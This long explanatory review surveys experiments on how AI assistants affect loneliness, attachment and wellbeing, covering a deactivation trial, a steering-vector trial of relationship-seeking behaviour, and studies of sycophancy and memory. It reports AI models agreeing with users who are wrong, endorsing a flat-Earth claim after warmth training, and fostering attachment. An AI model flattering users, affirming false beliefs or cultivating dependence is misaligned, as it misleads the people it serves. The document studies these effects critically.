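Most people do not use an assistant to seek closeness, so a trial that assigns emotional topics cannot show how everyday practical use affects them. People who have never used an assistant are also becoming hard to find. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore took assistants away from people who already relied on them.

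The researchers recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with the one-day group as the control. Because both groups had signed up for the same kind of study, participants were less likely to guess what answers the researchers hoped for or to quit when they learned their group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers could see from participants' ChatGPT accounts whether they had sent messages from another device.

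These participants used AI mainly for practical purposes. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and a fifth said they had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations.

Giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely than giving it up for one day. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group. The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differed from one another at the start.

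| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | No, but the gap widened over time |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |

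An effect of 0.10 is small. It would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. Mood and general psychological well-being did not change significantly. Working time did not change significantly either, so people do not seem to have worked longer because of the extra company or made time for it by working less.

Zhao and colleagues think assistants displace human contact, even when nobody uses them for company. If the assistant were blocked, Marta would have to ask the colleague at the next desk why her formula returns an error, and they might go on to talk about the manager or lunch. With the assistant available, she gets the formula in five seconds and doesn't talk to her colleague. No single exchange like this matters much, but there may be several a day.

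Participants' own descriptions partly support this. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 18.8% of the two-week group described seeking more contact with others, and 7.7% said explicitly that they had turned to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, neither of which involves asking for help. The largest share, 42.3%, noticed little or no change.

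The researchers also found that people who were socialising more, and enjoying it more, after one week were less lonely at the end, which could account for part of the effect. But people within the two-week group were not randomly assigned to socialise more, so the order of events only suggests that socialising reduced loneliness. Someone whose loneliness was easing for another reason might also go out more.

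People in the two-week group knew they were giving up ChatGPT, and many people already believe that time away from screens is good for their social lives, so some may have made an effort to see friends because they were in a study about going without AI. They also stood to earn an $80 bonus for staying off it, against $5.71 for the one-day group. More of the two-week group finished the trial (86% against 74%), which could distort the comparison, although correcting for dropout gave similar estimates. Only 81% of the finishers in the two-week group fully complied, so a stricter trial might have found a larger effect.

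Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use assistants again, those who had abstained were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. They also said they were using AI less, but the account records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use. Either the records were too few and too variable to detect a difference, or people overestimated how much they had changed.

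People who spent more time with an assistant each day did not benefit more from giving it up, as they should have if minutes of use cause loneliness. This bears on the link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes part of a person's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day. That would be hard to see in any four-week trial. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters differ from latecomers in other ways.

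### Why abstaining does not measure attachment

The abstention trial provides little evidence about emotional bonds with assistants. Zhao and colleagues did not ask whether participants missed ChatGPT, felt close to it or had been upset to lose it, and their loneliness scale concerns people's connections with other people. An assistant could replace many small conversations at work without its user feeling anything for it.

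The average mood of the 306 people in the longer group did not drop significantly, which suggests that two weeks without an assistant did not cause widespread distress. This is weak evidence about the few who are strongly attached. If they make up less than 1% of users, as the conversation records suggest, the group would have contained about three of them at most, too few to noticeably change the average.

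People attached to an assistant were probably underrepresented, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who says goodnight to Claude every evening, or has spent months restoring the same personality in each new chat, has an obvious reason to decline.

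## A trial that varied how strongly the assistant sought a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how an assistant behaved towards its users. In their main trial, run in spring 2025 and published that December, participants talked to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. The trials described so far varied what people talked about, whether they typed or spoke, or whether they used an assistant at all.

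The researchers define relationship-seeking behaviour as having two parts. The model gives signs of being human, such as humour, professed emotions or claims of personal experience, and it works towards a bond by disclosing more about "itself" over time and showing an interest in the user. If Marta, the invented accounts clerk, complained about her manager, a cold version might list three ways to answer him, while a warm one might add that it had been wondering how her week was going and that it can't stand unfairness either.

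### How a steering vector works

Users can undo written instructions, which are the obvious way to make a model warmer or colder. In one test, a simulated user asked the model halfway through a conversation to behave more like a tool. Models instructed to be warm dropped by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. A trial participant who made the same request would in effect have switched groups.

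Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector. As a language model reads text, it turns each word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers that revise it. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers' software adds to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

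The software multiplies the vector by a number, λ (lambda), and adds the result to the activations. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with activations of (0.2, 1.0) and a vector of (0.4, −0.2). With λ at 0.5, the new activations are (0.4, 0.9). With λ at −1, the software subtracts the vector and gets (−0.2, 1.2). With λ at 0, the activations don't change, so the model behaves as usual.

To find the vector, the team had language models write pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Software then adjusted the vector, but not the model itself, until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more probable. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point.

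The trial used five versions of the model, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Before the trial, 297 people tried the steered model and found it steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

However, the vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warm versions were probably also more agreeable, so its results cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreeableness.

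Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that was much smaller than the leading systems of 2025. Today's assistants are far more capable, and people might respond differently to the same warmth from a model that understood them better.

### A month of daily conversations

The researchers enrolled 2,028 UK adults and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 90% finished. The researchers randomised which version of the model each participant used, whether it could draw on earlier chats, and whether the participant discussed emotional or political topics. People in the emotional group chose from 25 subjects related to health, work and relationships. Those in the political group chose from 25 current issues, and the model was instructed to argue in favour of the proposal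 under discussion.

Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a further survey five weeks later.

The table gives the average differences over the month, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The first column compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The last row uses data only from the end of the trial.

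| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions | Emotional topics minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
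| Likely to seek companionship from AI in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

A warm manner mostly affected how people saw the AI. They felt better understood and thought of it as more of a friend, although on average they still considered it a tool. Emotional topics mostly affected what people did with the AI. Comfort with self-disclosure was high in every group, averaging 68 points, which suggests that people will confide in a chatbot without much encouragement.

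### Early appeal and later sadness

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the other half came from people growing to like the cold ones more. That growing liking may depend on the researchers paying participants to come back. Ordinary users who find an assistant dull can switch to another, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a more businesslike model would keep its users.

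The shrinking gap supports the researchers' objection to training on ratings of single exchanges, because such ratings would overstate the lasting advantage of warmth nearly threefold.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. But most of the rise came in the final week. By the last Friday, the conversations had ended for good rather than just for the week, and so had a paid study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. The rise is therefore weak evidence that attachment deepened over the month. The 6-point difference between warm and cold versions is much stronger evidence of attachment, because everyone faced the same ending.

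People also felt less understood over time, with scores falling by 1.7 points a week on average and by more with the warmer versions. One would expect these scores to rise in a growing friendship.

In the behavioural test, 44% of participants said goodbye to the AI, but the results only partly support the questionnaires. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got many, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal system would respond to a farewell. The response may have disappointed some of them, as 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

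People who had used a warm version for a month were also more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, whereas a single session with a warm version had no such effect. But the month-long group answered right after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered five weeks after their only one. Any effect of the single session may have faded by then, and the month-long group's increase after twenty sessions might fade too.

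### Why more warmth was not always better

On most measures, users responded most strongly at λ = 0.5. The warmest version was less engaging than the moderately warm one and produced less attachment. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. A model that claims a childhood or gushes over a small success may remind users that the childhood and the enthusiasm aren't real.

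To see where commercial systems fall on this range, the team gave 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model scored about the same as the trial's model would at λ = 0.28 (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.39).

This suggests that making a typical 2025 assistant somewhat warmer would increase people's attachment to it, but making it much warmer would put them off. However, nobody in the trial used a version at 0.28, and the researchers estimated the position of the peak from only five doses. They also accessed the models through a developer interface, so the scores don't reflect any instructions that companies add in their own apps. The trend may have continued or reversed in models released in 2026.

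### Four kinds of user

Averages can hide opposite reactions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant came to like the AI more or less over time and whether their separation distress rose. They call the first trend "liking" and the second "wanting".

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 45% | 23% |
| Separation distress did not rise | 13% | 19% |

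The 23% of people who came to want the AI more while liking it less fit the pattern that Berridge and Robinson described in addiction, and the researchers treat this as a possible sign of developing dependency. However, if wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other, 25% of people would be expected to show this pattern by chance. The 23% figure alone is therefore little evidence of dependency. It is more important to know whether a warm manner increases the share.

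The researchers express the increase as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology for how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to suffer harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the unexposed)

About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. For example, if 212 of every 1,000 people with a cold version and 255 of every 1,000 with a warm one showed the pattern, the difference would be 43 in 1,000, or about 1 in 23. The number was 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points, for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version compared with people who debated politics with a cold one. An earlier version of the paper gave 20 and 12, so the exact values depend somewhat on the analysis.

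"Harm" is a strong word for this, since someone could count as harmed if their sadness on Fridays rose from 5 to 10 points while the conversations grew a little dull. The trial also couldn't test whether people sought the AI out more, because the researchers scheduled every session. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen presents the pattern as addiction-like, which goes further than these measurements allow. The researchers themselves note that, unlike with drugs, the highest dose did not produce the most attachment.

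Some people reported more attachment regardless of which version they used. Heavy AI users scored about 11 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI. People who were lonelier or had fewer social contacts found the model less engaging, but were more inclined to seek companionship from AI afterwards. The researchers also ran 104 tests of whether particular groups were especially sensitive to a warm manner combined with emotional topics. None of the results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

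### No gain in wellbeing

Attachment would be less of a concern if the conversations made people's lives better. People felt slightly more positive right after talking to a warm version than a cold one, by about 3 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. The team also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the trial, and combined them into separate scores for emotional and social health. Neither score differed significantly between people who used warm versions and those who used cold ones.

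A warm manner almost certainly had no large effect on emotional health in either direction. The trial was large enough to narrow the plausible range to between 0.10 standard deviations worse and 0.06 better. Small effects remain possible. Loneliness fell by only 0.10 standard deviations when Zhao and colleagues had people give up assistants for two weeks, and this trial could easily have missed a difference of that size in social health.

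In the paper's earlier version, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations and only just statistically significant. The researchers suggest that talking to the AI about problems may have taken time away from something more useful, rather than causing harm directly.

### Do emotional topics make people dependent?

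Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points on average, and the effect grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. In contrast, Fang and colleagues reported in March 2025 that emotional dependence was slightly lower after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. That difference did not hold up in the team's revision, and the March tables help to explain why.

In the March analysis, people in the personal group scored 0.058 points lower on the five-point dependence scale, with a standard error of 0.020. Chance is unlikely to produce a difference that large relative to its standard error, but the standard error may be too small. The table lists 981 observations and 4,896 degrees of freedom, although the degrees of freedom should be slightly fewer than the observations. The larger figure would fit 4,905 rows of data, or five per participant. If the analysis treated each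 person's five rows as five different people, the correct standard error could be up to √5 times larger, or 0.045, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.058. A second analysis in the same paper accounted for repeated answers from the same person and put the difference at only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03.

Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot is less likely to explain the difference between the two trials. Both March analyses compared people as if they had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, but the open-ended group used it for longer (6.0 minutes a day against 5.1), and longer use went with more dependence. Without the adjustment, the personal group would probably have looked even less dependent relative to the open-ended group, and the two trials' results would have differed more.

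The two teams also asked participants about different things. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. Someone who has spent a week asking how to make up with their sister has advice to act on, unlike someone who has been arguing about NHS reform. Fang and colleagues used a much more extreme scale, which includes the statement that losing access to the chatbot would be unbearable.

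The closest equivalent in the UK trial is separation distress. Emotional topics raised it by an estimated 1.9 points out of 100, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 4.3. Converted to the same scale, the second ChatGPT analysis gives a difference of −0.5, with a plausible range from about −2 to 1. The conversion is rough, because people admit to sadness more easily than to unbearable loss, but the two results are compatible with each other and with no effect.

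The comparison groups probably account for some of the remaining difference. The UK trial compared emotional conversations with political debates in which the model always took one side. Those debates were unlikely to make people feel close to the model, so emotional topics could easily produce more closeness by comparison. In the ChatGPT trial, participants in the open-ended group could talk about their feelings whenever they liked. Even the "non-personal" prompts included whether to confront a noisy neighbour and how to handle a colleague who keeps missing deadlines, which is close to Marta's problem with her manager. The ChatGPT trial also used GPT-4o, while the UK trial used steered versions of Llama. Neither team tested both, so nobody knows whether the choice of model made a difference.

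The trials' results are more consistent on where people would seek support in future. In the UK trial, discussing emotional topics made people more inclined to turn to AI for companionship or support, which matches the shift in preference that Shi and colleagues found after personal conversations with ChatGPT.

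## Experiments on responsiveness, warmth and agreement

Someone who says that an assistant is "always there" for them may mean that it answers at once at any hour (availability), is as patient in its hundredth reply as in its first (steady quality), picks up on what they feel (attunement), or takes their side (agreement). Researchers have varied attunement and agreement in experiments, but have seldom isolated either one. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, could not separate warmth from agreement. The case for availability and steady quality still rests mostly on argument.

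### An exercise adviser with and without small talk

In 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard published an early trial of Laura, an animated exercise adviser that ran on people's home computers. The trial changed several of Laura's social behaviours at once. Laura spoke in a synthetic voice, and users chose their replies from a menu. Conversations lasted about ten minutes a day for 30 days.

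The researchers randomly assigned 101 people to three groups, and 89 finished. The first group recorded their exercise and read educational pages without an adviser. The second group also talked to Laura, an on-screen adviser with a businesslike manner. For the third group, Laura also made small talk and jokes, expressed sympathy, referred to earlier conversations, addressed the user as a friend, gestured more and moved closer on the screen.

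| Measure | Businesslike Laura | Sociable Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond after 7 days (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Bond after 27 days (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose a sentimental farewell | 35% | 69% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, at the end of the month | 6.25 | 6.22 |

The bond score comes from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the working relationship between therapist and client. Scores on its other two parts, which measure agreement on tasks and goals, did not differ significantly.

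Bickmore and Picard report a significant difference in bond both times, but the finding is less certain than it looks. They used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and so have a lower threshold for significance. The published averages also suggest a weaker result. For day 27, comparing them directly gives a t-value (the difference divided by its uncertainty) of about 1.2, compared with the reported 2.26 and a usual threshold of about 2. The researchers may have adjusted for something else.

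The farewells are better evidence. On the last day, users could choose a plain "Bye" or a line telling Laura that they would miss her, and twice as many chose the second in the sociable group as in the other group. In the UK trial, the warm and cold versions got similar numbers of goodbyes, but saying goodbye there took extra time, whereas picking the sentimental line from Laura's menu did not.

The sociable behaviour had no detectable effect on exercise. Among the least active participants, people with either version of Laura exercised 5.66 days a week, compared with 3.36 for people without an adviser. The researchers picked out this subgroup only after the study had begun, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that the advice helped and the friendliness added nothing. Similarly, people in the UK trial liked warm versions more but didn't find them more helpful.

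### Feeling heard

Laura's sympathy was scripted, but a language model can respond to what a person has written. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested what difference that makes. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply written by an AI or by a person. The researchers separately varied whether they told participants that the author was an AI or a human. People felt more heard after the AI's replies, but less heard if they thought an AI had written the reply. When the labels were truthful, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by either, according to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

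In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people also rated medical advice as more empathic when its stated author was a human rather than an AI. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average rating from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Advice labeled as coming from both a human and an AI was rated no more empathic than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

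These results help to show whether caring words work regardless of who wrote them, which the theory of perceived responsiveness leaves open. The words still work when people know an AI wrote them, though they seem to work less well.

Feeling close to someone goes beyond feeling heard once. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied closeness with a 15-minute exercise in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. But the 492 participants, all students in Germany, actually read answers prepared in advance. Six students had written some of the answers, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written the rest as six invented students.

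After emotional conversations, participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI characters than to the real students. The researchers think this was because the AI characters revealed more about themselves. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, though they still warmed to their partner.

The answers were written in advance, so no partner could respond to anything a participant wrote. The experiment therefore supports the idea from social penetration theory that mutual disclosure builds closeness, and shows that some closeness can develop without attunement. It applies less to ordinary assistants, which don't usually claim to have a childhood or a degree course. The experiment also used only six sets of human answers, so one or two reserved students could account for part of the AI's advantage.

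People may still avoid an AI that would have comforted them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labeled. Three studies used imagined situations, and a fourth used participants' own experiences. People preferred to hear from a human, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they chose. Those ratings may overstate how good the AI replies are in general, since people probably chose the AI when they expected it to do well. Choosing a human was also easier than it often is in life, because a human reply was always available.

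### Advice that takes the user's side

Attentive replies are often agreeable as well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

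The team then ran three experiments on how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The table shows the estimated effect of an agreeing reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on 7-point scales.

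| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of using the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the agreeing source more. In the live chat, trust in its competence rose by 8% and trust in its morals by 9%. Agreement affected people's judgement of the conflict less in the live chat than in the imagined cases, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels.

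The first experiment separates warmth from agreement most cleanly. Each reply had two versions with the same content, one machine-like and one that sounded like a close friend. The friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right, wanted to make amends or would return, while agreement affected all three. But a single written reply about somebody else's quarrel is a weak test of tone. In the UK trial, tone had clear effects over the course of a month.

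In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply more and were more willing to return when they thought a person had written it. But labelling the reply as human or AI made no significant difference to how much agreement swayed their judgement. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may therefore make them less trusting of it and less willing to return, but no less swayed by its flattery.

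"Dependence" in the paper's title is too strong if readers take it to mean emotional dependence, because the experiments measured only whether people would use the same source for similar questions. In the live chat, the disagreeing model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the preference for the agreeing model may therefore just be a dislike of being told off.

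### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives. In their main trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All versions had the same instructions on tone and no memory of earlier conversations.

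People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the agreeing assistant than with the neutral one. People with the agreeing assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a difference of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant.

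They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. This effect is small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and would put an average person at about the 42nd percentile for satisfaction. They did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that being easily understood by an assistant makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. Satisfaction was indeed lower among those for whom the assistant came closest to matching people, but that comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't establish the cause.

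It is also unclear whether the agreeing assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the researchers measured satisfaction weekly and the group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys. Satisfaction was a planned but exploratory outcome, so the result needs repeating.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had a single conversation with the agreeing assistant expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough (0.26). These effects could make it harder to go back to people, but the experiment measured expectations rather than behaviour, and the three-week trial found no loss of time with others.

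The team did not separate agreement from attunement as cleanly as it seems. GPT-4o tends to agree by default, so the researchers added a second step to remove "validating or affirming language" from the neutral replies. That step could have removed "you were right to refuse", which endorses an action, but also "that sounds exhausting", which only acknowledges a feeling. Participants may have reacted to the lack of sympathy as well as the lack of agreement.

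Many people want an agreeing assistant, even after trying others. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled versions and chose one to continue with. The agreeing version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

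### Why warmth brings agreement with it

Training a model only for a kinder tone may also make it more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

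On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels low suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so training on new replies did not by itself cause the problem. Because the warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, a developer who relied on those tests could miss the change.

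Part of the link between warmth and agreement may come from how the team defined warmth. Their warm replies included empathy, informal language and words such as "we", but also validating language, and a model trained on replies that validate people will learn to validate them. The study doesn't show that every method of making a model warm would have this effect, and the researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They tested the accuracy of the models' answers, so the study cannot show whether users became more attached to the warm versions.

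### Constant availability and steady quality

Users often say they feel close to an assistant because it is always available, but none of these trials varied availability. All participants could get replies equally quickly, and in the longer trials the researchers usually decided how often people talked to the assistant. Zhao and colleagues came closest by taking assistants away for two weeks, but this also removed the attention, the agreement and the help with spreadsheets, so it didn't isolate the effect of availability.

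Availability could matter because the assistant replies quickly, is there at night, or never gets tired. Wenger and colleagues list wide access, freedom from fatigue and consistent quality among the possible advantages of AI empathy, but their experiments compared human and AI replies without testing these advantages.

Availability alone is unlikely to create a bond. Search engines are also available at all hours, and few people grieve when one changes. More plausibly, availability gives the other qualities more chances to have an effect, especially when no person is around. The people in Wenger and colleagues' studies usually chose a human when they could have one, but late at night Marta can choose only between the assistant and nobody.

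Researchers could test whether availability deepens attachment by giving everyone the same assistant but closing it at night for half of them, or delaying its replies to that half by ten minutes. If availability matters, people with the restricted version should become less inclined to turn to it first when upset, even if they like each reply just as much. But a delay might have the opposite effect if it makes a reply seem more considered.

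Steady quality is separate from availability, since a friend can be reachable at any hour but rude, and a therapist can be patient but available for only one hour a week. To isolate the effect of steady quality, researchers would have to make an assistant occasionally curt or distracted while keeping its average quality the same. It's unclear whether this would drive users away, because people keep playing slot machines, which pay out unpredictably.

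A consistent assistant can also become repetitive. Laura's scripts varied from day to day, but most of the participants Bickmore and Picard interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point, and a few said this made them less motivated to exercise. Trials of language models have had mixed results. In the UK trial, people felt less understood as the month went on, while in the three-week trial, people using the agreeing and neutral versions of GPT-4o felt slightly more understood over time. The trials used different models, topics and schedules, any of which could explain the difference.

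### How ratings reward these qualities

Training on ratings can make an assistant more agreeable without anyone intending it, and raters need only a slight preference for this to happen. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate replies, one of which takes the user's side, and prefer that one 55 times out of 100. A common method turns such choices into scores by assuming that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

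where e is about 2.718. A preference of 55% corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. Training then makes higher-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty, β (beta), for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best trade-off between the two is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ β)

If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop short of the theoretical result, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

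Raters can reward attunement and agreement because both are visible in a single reply. Their ratings have little to do with availability, which depends on the company running enough computers. The ratings also don't measure later effects, such as whether the user apologised to a friend or felt less satisfied with other people a few weeks later.

Parts of this explanation have direct support. In all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the agreeing replies roughly 9% to 15% higher in quality. The researchers argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, and that companies have little reason to stop this because agreement encourages people to return. But in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable.

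The experiments show what people reward, but not how much of any commercial model's manner came from those rewards. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it may also come from human conversations in the training text, where kind people often soften the truth. Separating the two sources would require training copies of one model on the same text, some with immediate ratings and some with ratings that users give weeks later, then comparing how often each copy agrees with users.

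## Experiments on memory and personalisation

Memory means carrying information from earlier conversations into later ones, so it can't affect someone until their second conversation, whereas warmth and agreement can affect them within a single reply. Personalisation is broader than memory because it also includes adapting replies to a profile or settings that the user has filled in.

### How an assistant remembers

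Talking to a language model does not normally change it. When Marta, the invented accounts clerk, opens a new conversation, the model has no record of the last one. The company's software has to add any information it needs about her to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes a reply. Marta sees only her own question, but the model may also receive a note that her manager is often late with data. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so developers commonly insert summaries instead of full transcripts, as Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*.

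ChatGPT can use information from all the sources in the table, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

| Source | How the information gets there | Example for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | The user asks the assistant to remember something, or the assistant saves it as useful | She works in accounts at a building firm |
| Summary of past chats | Software condenses earlier conversations and keeps the result up to date | She and her manager have been arguing about late figures |
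| Retrieval | Software looks through past chats or files for anything relevant to the new message | The reply she sent him last month |
| Custom instructions | The user writes them | Keep emails short and not too formal |
| Connected accounts | The user gives access to another service, such as Gmail | Her manager's latest message |

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which ChatGPT mostly added to when a user told it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats, and in June 2026 it released a more capable version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The new version can also revise what it has stored, for example by putting a note about a July trip to Singapore into the past tense once the trip is over. On OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according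 to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a fact that ChatGPT saved from it. Turning memory off leaves the old chats in place, so ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

### Why people expect memory to deepen a bond

Many researchers think that memory makes people more attached. Shi and colleagues say so in their argument about how people stumble into emotional dependence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, warns that emotional bonds can deepen when a chatbot remembers personal details and a shared history. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI mental health support, draws a parallel with social penetration theory, in which closeness grows through shared experience.

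*Memory in the Chatbot* (Xing, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposed an experiment on two ways that a chatbot's memory could affect how much people confide in it. Being remembered might make people feel closer to the chatbot and share more, but it might also worry them about privacy and make them share less. If both happen, an experiment could find no average effect even though memory matters a lot to individual users.

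### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Tailored to you*. Participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included what makes a healthy relationship, a time when someone had hurt them, and how to prepare for a difficult conversation. The final analysis included 992 people.

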